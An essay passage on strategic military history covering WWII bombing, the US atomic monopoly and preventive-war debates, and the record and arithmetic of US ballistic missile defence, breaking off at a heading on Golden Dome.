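### Schweinfurt and the escort fighters

The Americans bombed by day so that crews could see their targets, and relied on heavily armed bombers flying in close formation to defend themselves. On 14 October 1943 they sent 291 of these bombers to Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Bearings were a model target under the industrial web theory because almost every machine needs them. German fighters waited to attack until the American escorts ran low on fuel and turned back, and 60 bombers did not return.

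American crews had to complete 25 missions before going home. At the Schweinfurt rate of loss, a crew would have had less than one chance in a hundred of doing so. The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

German industry used the pause to move bearing production to other sites. It also drew on stocks, bought bearings from Sweden and redesigned machines to need fewer of them. The tactical school had treated the economy as a fixed mechanism, but managers could replace or do without much of what bombers destroyed. German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, and aircraft production rose from about 15,600 in 1942 to 39,800 in 1944. These totals understate the effect of bombing. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that British attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the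 growth of arms output for months, and without bombing the peak would presumably have been higher.

Long-range fighters shifted the air war in the Allies' favor. From December 1943 the Americans used the P-51 Mustang, which could escort bombers to Berlin and back with droppable fuel tanks. Commanders soon allowed escorts to leave the bombers and hunt German fighters. Germany could replace the aircraft it lost but not the experienced pilots, and by the invasion of France in June 1944 its air force could barely oppose the Allies in the air.

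Douhet had partly predicted this. He said that an air force must first win command of the air, but he wanted to do it by destroying the enemy's bases and aircraft factories, which he called "nests and eggs", rather than by fighting in the air. The Allies bombed these targets for months while German factories produced more aircraft than ever. They won command of the air mainly by shooting down German aircraft with fighters, which Douhet had considered a waste of money.

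Once the Allies controlled the air, their bombers could concentrate on a target that Germany could not easily replace, the plants that made petrol from coal. The attacks began in earnest in May 1944, and the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. New fighters stood idle, and new pilots got too little flying time to learn to fly them. The tactical school had been right that a modern economy has weak points, but the Americans took two years of war to find this one and needed long-range escort fighters to reach it.

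### What bombing achieved

*Airpower Was Decisive* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how the US government sent more than a thousand people to investigate the effects of its bombing. In 1945 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in the war in western Europe, and advocates of air power have quoted the word ever since. That conclusion covered all uses of aircraft, including support for armies and attacks on submarines. The Survey's findings about the bombing of cities were much less encouraging. It found that German civilians lost confidence in their leaders and in victory, but under a police state they kept working as long as they had the means to.

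Japan looks like a better case for Douhet. From March 1945 American bombers burned large parts of more than sixty cities. One night's raid on Tokyo killed perhaps 100,000 people. Japan surrendered in August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, without an invasion of its main islands. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or any planned invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later objected that the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders supported this conclusion much less strongly than the Survey claimed. American submarines had also sunk most of Japan's merchant fleet by then, so bombing alone cannot explain the surrender.

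In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examines 33 air campaigns. He argues that punishment, which makes civilians suffer until their government gives in, almost never works with conventional bombs, because governments will accept heavy civilian losses over interests they consider vital and people under bombardment are too busy surviving to overthrow their leaders. Denial, which convinces a government that its military plans will fail, sometimes works. Pape thinks Japan surrendered because its leaders lost hope of stopping an invasion, above all after the Soviet attack in Manchuria. He thinks Germany was never coerced, since it fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of it.

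Critics have questioned how Pape sorted his cases, because most campaigns mix punishment with denial. But Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar result in a 2001 statistical study. They found that coercion by bombing succeeded more often when the target's military forces were vulnerable, and that the vulnerability of its civilians made no measurable difference.

Historians who rate bombing more highly mostly make a different claim. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), Richard Overy stresses the resources Germany had to divert to defence. By 1944 air defence was using about a third of its heavy guns, and most of its fighters were over Germany instead of supporting its armies. Phillips O'Brien goes further in *How the War Was Won* (2015), arguing that the air and sea war used up far more of Germany's war production than the famous land battles did. This is a strong argument that bombing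 helped to win the war, although Britain and the United States also spent enormous sums on bombers, and it is compatible with nearly everything Pape says. It offers little support for Douhet's promise that bombers would win in days by terrifying civilians, because they helped over several years by wearing down an enemy that large armies were also fighting. Even after winning the air war, the Allies needed almost another year and an invasion from both sides to defeat Germany.

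Douhet's American translator took a more favorable view during the war. In a note to the passage on social collapse, he suggested that German bombing had caused exactly such a collapse in Poland, France and several other countries in 1940 and 1941. The Netherlands is his best example, because it surrendered within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam and a threat to bomb Utrecht. But the German army was already deep inside the country, as it was in the other countries.

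Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, argued in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) that nuclear weapons had rescued much of Douhet's theory. Douhet's worst error had been to overestimate the damage that a ton of bombs could do, and nuclear weapons made up the difference many times over. A single aircraft destroyed more than four square miles of Hiroshima, which by Douhet's own arithmetic would have taken nearly 600 bombers. Nuclear weapons also removed much of the protection that radar and fighters had provided. The defenders of Schweinfurt had shot down only one bomber in five, which was enough because the Americans had to keep coming back, whereas a nuclear bomber has to get through only once.

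## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. It remained the only country with nuclear weapons until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Its lead was far more complete than Britain's in 1906, when rival navies still had older battleships. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, called the bomb a "master card" in his diary before the first test. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Europe.

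### How long Americans expected it to last

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). Most scientists expected it sooner. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the project for President Roosevelt, had warned Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up in three or four years. A group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck gave a similar figure in June 1945. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the bomb, guessed five years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* also quotes Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, but his range was too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

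| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years to reach the American position of that date |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start |
| Groves | 1945 | Up to 20 years |
| Seitz and Bethe | March 1946 | About five years |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
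| CIA | September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The intelligence forecast of October 1946 rested on very little evidence, but analysts kept it almost unchanged for three years, according to a history published by the CIA. A 1948 version, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb. The CIA repeated these dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. An American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the head of the CIA, argued that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", as the National Security Archive records. That is true of its earliest date, but its most probable date was almost four years too late.

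Groves and the scientists disagreed mainly about what was hard to copy. Groves thought it was the factories. In June 1945 he had met with executives from the companies that built them, and one executive, James Rafferty, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant for gaseous diffusion, which separates the uranium used in bombs by pumping a gas through millions of very fine filters. In a 1948 magazine article quoted by War on the Rocks, Groves wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them the complete blueprints. The scientists paid more attention to the physics, which was no secret. They also knew that the bombing of Hiroshima had publicly shown that a bomb would work, which had been the hardest question.

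Rafferty had estimated how long it would take to copy one particular diffusion plant. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces from ordinary uranium, so it did not need such a plant.

Uranium was Groves's other reason for confidence. In 1944 the United States and Britain had set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's ore as possible, above all from the Belgian Congo, in an attempt to keep their lead by controlling a scarce input. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore of its own. The trust did slow the Soviets down, but in 1945 they found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, later said that this had saved a year. The Soviets then opened mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and they needed much less high-grade ore than Groves had assumed.

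### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet programme

Groves's remark about blueprints was close to what had happened. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, spied for the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and the explosive lenses that squeezed its core. The Soviets based their first bomb closely on this design. Others also passed on information from Los Alamos. Ord (2022), a study of lessons from the atomic bomb for other technologies, calls Soviet spying a "dramatic success".

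How much time Fuchs saved is less certain. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies would have saved it two or three years at most. His best evidence is that Soviet scientists were also working on their own design, which they tested in 1951 and which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin emphasises how much work the Soviets still had to do once they had the secrets. They had to check the stolen figures, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who ran the programme, suspected they might be a trick. The Soviets also had the Smyth Report, an official history of the American project that the US government had published in August 1945.

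Plutonium supply probably held back the Soviet programme more than bomb design did. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway notes that the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. Receiving the rest of the design early helps a country little while it is waiting for its reactor to produce plutonium. The programme astonished Washington, but its first test came 20 months later than the date the Soviet government had set in 1946.

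The Soviet effort had been small until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bomb fell, Stalin set up a committee under Beria and gave it almost unlimited resources. The American use of the bomb therefore started the crash programme that ended the monopoly, although Stalin would surely have built a bomb eventually.

### How little the monopoly could do at first

For years hardly anyone knew how many bombs the United States had. Early in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, asked in a speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government did not release a full series of stockpile figures until the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*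 (1993). Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives a different series.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, official figures | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Bombs, Gartner's figures | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |
| Total explosive power, official (kilotons) | 40 | 180 | 260 | 1,250 | 4,190 | 9,530 |

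The official figures are better because they come from the department that built the weapons. In both series, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948.

The few atomic bombs the United States had were not ready to use. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman how weak the arsenal was, and the president was visibly shocked. According to David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), all the bombs were still unassembled as late as mid-1948, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, and all belonged to one group in New Mexico. The B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so any attack would need bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa.

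American war plans required far larger forces than these. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946. The first joint plan, from that year, called for dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, in October 1948. A few months later he ordered all his crews to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. None of the 150 crews that flew completed the mission as directed, and few found the city, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. They would have had more trouble over the Soviet Union, where they would have been under fire and had few good maps. When a later plan raised the number of target areas to 123, the command had enough information to attack only 60.

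### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked the heads of the armed services whether an atomic attack would defeat the Soviet Union. They appointed six officers from the air force, army and navy, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the war plan at the time, codenamed TROJAN, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities in about 30 days, including eight bombs on Moscow and seven on Leningrad.

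The committee's instructions left out the question of whether the bombers would get through. It therefore assumed that every bomb would reach its target area, and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. On those generous assumptions, it estimated that the attack would:

- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities;
- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently;
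- probably put all production of high-octane aviation fuel out of action, but damage only about 1 per cent of electricity generation.

Harmon and his colleagues concluded that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the country. Most of the population would become more hostile to the United States and more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, although it would run short of fuel later. The Soviet government had recently won a war with Germany in which some 27 million of its people died, so it was unlikely to give up after losing a tenth as many.

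The estimate also shows how much the armed forces had learned from the bombing of Germany. Harmon and colleagues expected Soviet managers to repair and convert bombed factories as the Germans had, though less efficiently.

The officers still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and they recommended making every reasonable effort to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. The service chiefs broadly accepted the report, although they thought its claims about Soviet morale could only be informed opinion. They also expected the worst damage to fall on vital industries such as oil.

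The next war plan, approved in December 1949, called for dropping 292 atomic bombs in three months and still assumed that the Soviets would overrun most of western Europe. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa and return to the continent about two years later. Holloway compares this plan to refighting the campaigns of 1942 to 1945. He finds from the fragmentary Soviet evidence that Soviet planners expected much the same kind of war.

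### What the bomb bought in Europe

Byrnes tested the bomb's diplomatic value in September 1945, when the victorious powers' foreign ministers met in London to discuss peace treaties. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet minister, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The Soviets refused to concede anything important, and the conference ended without agreement. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness". He feared that any concession would look like a response to the bomb and encourage the Americans to demand more.

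Over the next three years communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia. In June Stalin blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy in eastern Europe.

But Stalin may have wanted more than eastern Europe. In March 1949 Winston Churchill told an audience in Boston that without the American bomb, the communists would already have taken over Europe and bombarded London. His claim is impossible to test. Nobody has found a Soviet plan to invade western Europe in those years, and the Soviet Union was too exhausted to want another great war.

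The Berlin blockade is the best evidence that the atomic monopoly restrained the Soviet Union. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend it with nuclear weapons. The aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and Stalin probably had some idea how few bombs there were, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on uranium and plutonium production figures. Soviet forces nevertheless left the American and British transport aircraft supplying the city almost entirely alone, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The airlift broke the blockade, but the most likely reason Soviet fighters did not stop the airlift is fear of war, and the bomb must have added to that fear.

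Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. I find this more convincing than the view that it had only one of these effects, because it explains both why he blockaded Berlin and why he did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city.

The bomb had a larger effect on American policy. It gave the United States enough confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to help defend western Europe even though it had sent most of its wartime army home. The promise outlasted the monopoly by many decades. This was a substantial political gain, but it came about because allies wanted protection, not because the Soviet Union had submitted.

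### Two ways to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb

American officials discussed two ways to stop the Soviet programme before it succeeded, an international agreement and a war.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, from the mines to the reactors. It would have wide powers of inspection, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system was working.

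Soviet leaders thought the Baruch Plan would lock in the American advantage. They would have to open their country to foreign inspectors and abandon their programme while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, only the Americans would know how to build more. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its weapons within three months and countries would discuss controls separately, but neither side would go first. Time reported that Groves had told the Senate inspectors must be able to go "into every man's house", and Stalin would never have allowed that. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

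A more generous American offer would probably have failed too, because Stalin had committed to building a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan. But the plan shows why it is hard to turn a temporary lead into a permanent agreement. The leader wants to keep its advantage until it is sure that everyone else has complied, and the others have little reason to comply until the leader gives it up.

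The second option was preventive war, attacking a rival now to avoid fighting it later on worse terms. Its most famous advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. From 1945 he hoped that the United States would use its monopoly to force the Soviet Union into an international system. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School in London that the choices were war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted war at once. He denied this for years, but in 1959 he told the BBC that he had favoured pressing the Soviets to accept Baruch's proposal, and that war might have been necessary if they kept refusing. He was therefore prepared to see the threat carried out, though he thought it would probably work.

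Groves wrote privately in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became dangerous. Such ideas were widespread among American officers after the war, according to the military historian Gentile, but the officers were often cryptic about them because most Americans disapproved of striking first. But in 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet Union's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if someone gave him the order.

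Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) argues that interest in preventive war was much more common than historians had recognised, and that it reached senior officials. They knew that the American advantage would shrink, which gave them a reason to force a confrontation before it did. But a directive that Truman approved in November 1948 ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union, and NSC 68, the strategy review that followed the Soviet atomic test, also rejected preventive war.

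### Whether the United States could have used its lead

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) asks why the United States did not use its four years alone with the bomb to prevent anyone else from getting one. It considers both the practical obstacles and American reluctance to fight a preventive war.

Until at least 1948, practical obstacles alone were enough to rule out a preventive war. Thirteen unassembled bombs could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. By 1949 the United States had 170, but the Harmon committee noted that American intelligence knew too little about Soviet atomic installations to justify aiming a single bomb at them. This was fatal to any plan for preventing a Soviet bomb. The planned attacks on 70 cities would probably have missed most of the installations, so the United States could have killed millions of people without stopping the programme.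 Meanwhile the Soviet army would have occupied much of western Europe, which the war was supposed to protect. To be sure of ending the programme, American troops would have had to occupy the Soviet Union, which Germany had failed to conquer with more than three million men.

This weakness was partly a choice, because Truman kept military spending low and the stockpile grew slowly in part because nobody treated it as urgent. A government determined to make its monopoly permanent could have started building bombs, bombers and bases at full speed in 1945. It might then have had in 1947 roughly the force it actually had in 1949, which was still not enough by Harmon's estimate.

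The better test of American will came after the monopoly ended. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons by 1953 and 1,703 by 1954, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 150 and few aircraft that could reach American cities. Trachtenberg regards this as the period when the United States was strongest, and it did become more willing to take risks. In a 1953 memorandum, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he did not start one. The United States also fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using nuclear weapons, even though it had a large advantage and was losing for part of the war. Officials found few good targets there, feared a wider war, and faced strong opposition from allies.

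In the 1940s, the United States was mostly unable to turn its atomic lead into lasting control. In the early 1950s it could have done far more damage at far less risk to itself, and it failed to gain such control mostly because it chose not to try. Even then, someone would have had to govern the ruins after a successful attack, and the Soviets could still have retaliated against western Europe.

### The hydrogen bomb

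The Soviet test persuaded Truman to pursue a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a second stage in which light atoms fuse. Truman announced the programme on 31 January 1950. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale device, codenamed Mike, with a force of about 10 megatons, more than 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The new lead was short, though how short depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets tested an intermediate type in August 1953, "a scant nine months" after Mike, in the words of a CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. They first tested a true two-stage weapon in November 1955, three years after Mike. But Mike filled a building with refrigeration equipment and was too large for any aircraft to carry. The United States first tested designs suitable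 for bombers in the spring of 1954, less than two years before the Soviets dropped their two-stage weapon from an aircraft. The Soviets developed it without a stolen blueprint like the one Fuchs had given them for their first atomic bomb.

Hydrogen bombs made numerical superiority less useful, because a few of them could do unbearable damage. In March 1954 Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five would obliterate several million people in London. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that the winds would spread the fallout of a major war across the Northern Hemisphere. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, recalled going home encouraged, having realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them".

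The United States had 2,422 nuclear weapons in 1955, perhaps ten times as many as Khrushchev had to threaten it with. The Soviet Union would not have forces that could reliably survive a first strike and retaliate until the 1960s. An American surprise attack in the later 1950s might have destroyed most of the Soviet forces able to reach the United States. But according to Holloway, by the mid-1950s the leaders on both sides already regarded nuclear war as unacceptable, and each knew that the other did too.

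## Ballistic missile defence from Safeguard to Golden Dome

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a secure second-strike capability. A defence that stopped nearly every missile would have given its owner something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and some writers now expect AGI to build such a defence. The United States has been trying to build one since 1957. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists, reports that the country has spent more than $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, and that none of its systems has proved effective against realistic intercontinental attacks.

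### Three chances to hit a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for only a few minutes and then coasts through space. A flight from North Korea to Boston covers about 11,000 km and takes about 40 minutes. A defender can attack the missile while its engines burn (the boost phase), while its warhead coasts (the midcourse phase) or after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere (the terminal phase).

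During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, satellites can see the missile's bright exhaust, and one hit can stop all its warheads because it has not yet released them. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air must usually start within about 500 km of the intercept point, and must launch less than a minute after sensors detect the threat. Only interceptors in orbit can be that close to launch sites deep inside Russia or China.

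The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and interceptors at one or two sites can cover a whole continent. But it is difficult to tell the warhead from everything around it. With no air to slow it down, a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release dozens of these balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. It can also explode a nuclear weapon in space to blind the defender's radars. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and many radars could not track objects behind it.

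The terminal phase lasts less than a minute. Air strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so, and a warhead that manoeuvres is harder to hit. Terminal interceptors have to be close to whatever they protect, so those outside one city cannot help another. The defender has to protect every city separately, while the attacker can send all its warheads to one. Douhet's argument about the twenty cities, which no longer held for bombers after radar, therefore applies to terminal missile defence.

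### How many warheads get through

Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and the defender fires four at every warhead. If the four attempts are independent, like coin tosses, a warhead gets through only when all of them miss. The chance of that is

(1 − 0.55)⁴ = 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 per cent. Against 1,000 warheads the defender would use 4,000 interceptors, and about 41 warheads would still arrive. A single one over a large city could kill a million people. Against ten warheads the defender would use 40 interceptors and would have about a two in three chance of stopping them all.

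On these assumptions the defender could solve the problem by spending more, since eight interceptors per warhead would let fewer than two of the 1,000 through. But interceptors of the same design share its flaws, and they all rely on the same radars. Suppose that in 30 per cent of engagements something defeats every interceptor, such as a faulty sensor or a radar that picks the wrong object, and that in the rest each interceptor succeeds 79 per cent of the time. The average for a single shot is still 55 per cent, so one-shot tests would show the same success rate as before. With four interceptors per warhead, however, about 300 of the 1,000 warheads would get through, and firing eighty at each would hardly help. If the flaw affected the whole attack, the defender would have a 30 per cent chance of stopping nothing.

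Decoys make the defender's position even worse. If each of 1,000 warheads travels with nine identical-looking decoys, the defender sees 10,000 objects and needs 40,000 interceptors to fire four at each. If it has only 4,000, the best it can do is fire one each at 4,000 objects chosen at random, which would stop about 220 warheads and let about 780 through. Real decoys are not perfect, but they are much cheaper than interceptors.

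A defender could save interceptors by checking whether the first shot worked before firing again. That requires sensors that can tell whether the destroyed object was the warhead, so the defender still has to distinguish warheads from decoys.

### Sentinel, Safeguard and multiple warheads

In a September 1967 speech, US defense secretary Robert McNamara opposed building a large missile defence. He argued that the Soviet Union would respond by adding missiles, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. In the same speech he announced a small system, soon named Sentinel, to protect American cities from China, which had no ICBMs yet. Its long-range Spartan interceptors would destroy warheads in space with nuclear explosions of several megatons, and its short-range Sprint interceptors would stop any remaining warheads in the atmosphere.

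Many people in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want nuclear weapons near their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon changed the system's main task to protecting missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. This aim was more modest and achievable. Unlike a defence of cities, which would fail if half of them were destroyed, a defence of silos could lose half of the missiles and still preserve the country's ability to retaliate.

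Meanwhile, both superpowers were preparing to overwhelm each other's defences with multiple warheads. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries a small rocket stage that adjusts its course between releases to send each warhead to a different target. The United States deployed its first such missile, the three-warhead Minuteman III, in 1970. The Pentagon justified MIRVs largely as a way to penetrate the defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. In the arithmetic above, adding two warheads to a missile forces the defender to buy eight more interceptors.

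The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled between 1970 and 1975, although the number of missiles hardly changed. The Soviet Union then deployed its own MIRVs, including up to ten warheads on each SS-18 missile. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) shows that American officers also wanted MIRVs to cover more targets, so missile defence was not the only cause. Both countries kept the extra warheads after giving up most of their defences.

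The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, and the Americans kept one in North Dakota, beside a field of Minuteman missiles. The American site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. The army began shutting it down in February 1976, after the country had spent about $6 billion. A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of Soviet warheads, and the interceptors' own nuclear explosions might have blinded the radars that guided them.

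### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, revived the aim of defending the whole population, which Safeguard had dropped. Reagan acknowledged in the speech that a country with both a shield and offensive missiles might look aggressive. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

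Early plans relied on lasers and particle beams, which could strike at or near the speed of light. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel with access to classified research found that every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The panel estimated that, even in the best case, scientists would need a decade or more of research to learn whether such weapons could be effective.

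Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, had set a stricter standard in February 1985. A defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the enemy would spend to overcome the addition. Nitze's cost test became official policy that year. It is a demanding test in any countermeasure race because it compares only what each side must spend on the next step, regardless of what the defence has already cost.

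The programme later turned to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find a rising missile and ram it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces the general idea to an air force project of 1961. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would pass the cost test, and that a $1 billion trial of 100 satellites was worthwhile. They assumed that a satellite had about 600 seconds to reach an SS-18 before the missile finished releasing its warheads. The physicist Richard Garwin replied that the Soviets already had faster-burning missiles and could build ones that burned for only 100 seconds.

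Stein and colleagues side mostly with Garwin. They calculate that the SS-18's engines burned for about 250 seconds, based on data from a Russian space rocket that uses the missile's first two stages, and they allow another 100 seconds for the release of most of its warheads. An interceptor that hit at 595 seconds would arrive after nine of the ten warheads had left. Canavan and Teller also assumed that interceptors could reach 6 km per second, while a failed 1992 test was meant to test a speed of 2 km per second. The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles soon after taking office.

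In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who had worked on arms policy, to examine the claim by some of Reagan's admirers that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. Soviet weapons designers used the American programme to get approval in 1985 for a large set of space and missile defence projects, but most never got far. A mock-up of a laser battle station fell into the Pacific in May 1987. Soviet experts had meanwhile concluded that they could defeat an American shield more cheaply with decoys, better missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

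Podvig finds little sign that SDI forced the Soviet Union to disarm, and he argues that it held up arms reductions. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their ballistic missiles, but the talks failed because Reagan would not confine SDI research to the laboratory. SDI affected Soviet policy while it was still only a plan, but it did not give the United States control over that policy. Gorbachev made most of his later concessions after he had stopped insisting on limits to SDI.

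### The ground-based system

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush wanted a limited defence against countries such as North Korea (Trachtenberg, *Defending America*, 2025). To meet Bush's 2004 deadline, the Pentagon exempted the new Ground-based Midcourse Defense system from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them. The system now has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. They carry no explosives and destroy a warhead by colliding with it.

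They hit their targets in 11 of the 20 intercept tests between 1999 and early 2025, which is the 55 per cent used above. The American Physical Society considers even this record flattering:

- Only two tests used targets that imitated warheads from ICBM-range missiles.
- Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference.
- In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target against a dark background.
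- No test included several attacking missiles at once.

At four interceptors per warhead, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads without good decoys. The panel thinks the system may offer some protection against one or a few simple missiles but won't be able to reliably stop more than that in the next 15 years. The Pentagon's own testing office rates the system somewhat higher, saying it has demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which built the system, rejected the conclusions of an earlier edition of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

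The system fails Nitze's cost test by a wide margin. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, so four cost $280 million, while the panel estimates from an older American missile that one more ICBM would cost about $20 million. Planned replacement interceptors are expected to cost more than $500 million each, although each will carry several devices for hitting targets instead of one.

### Golden Dome

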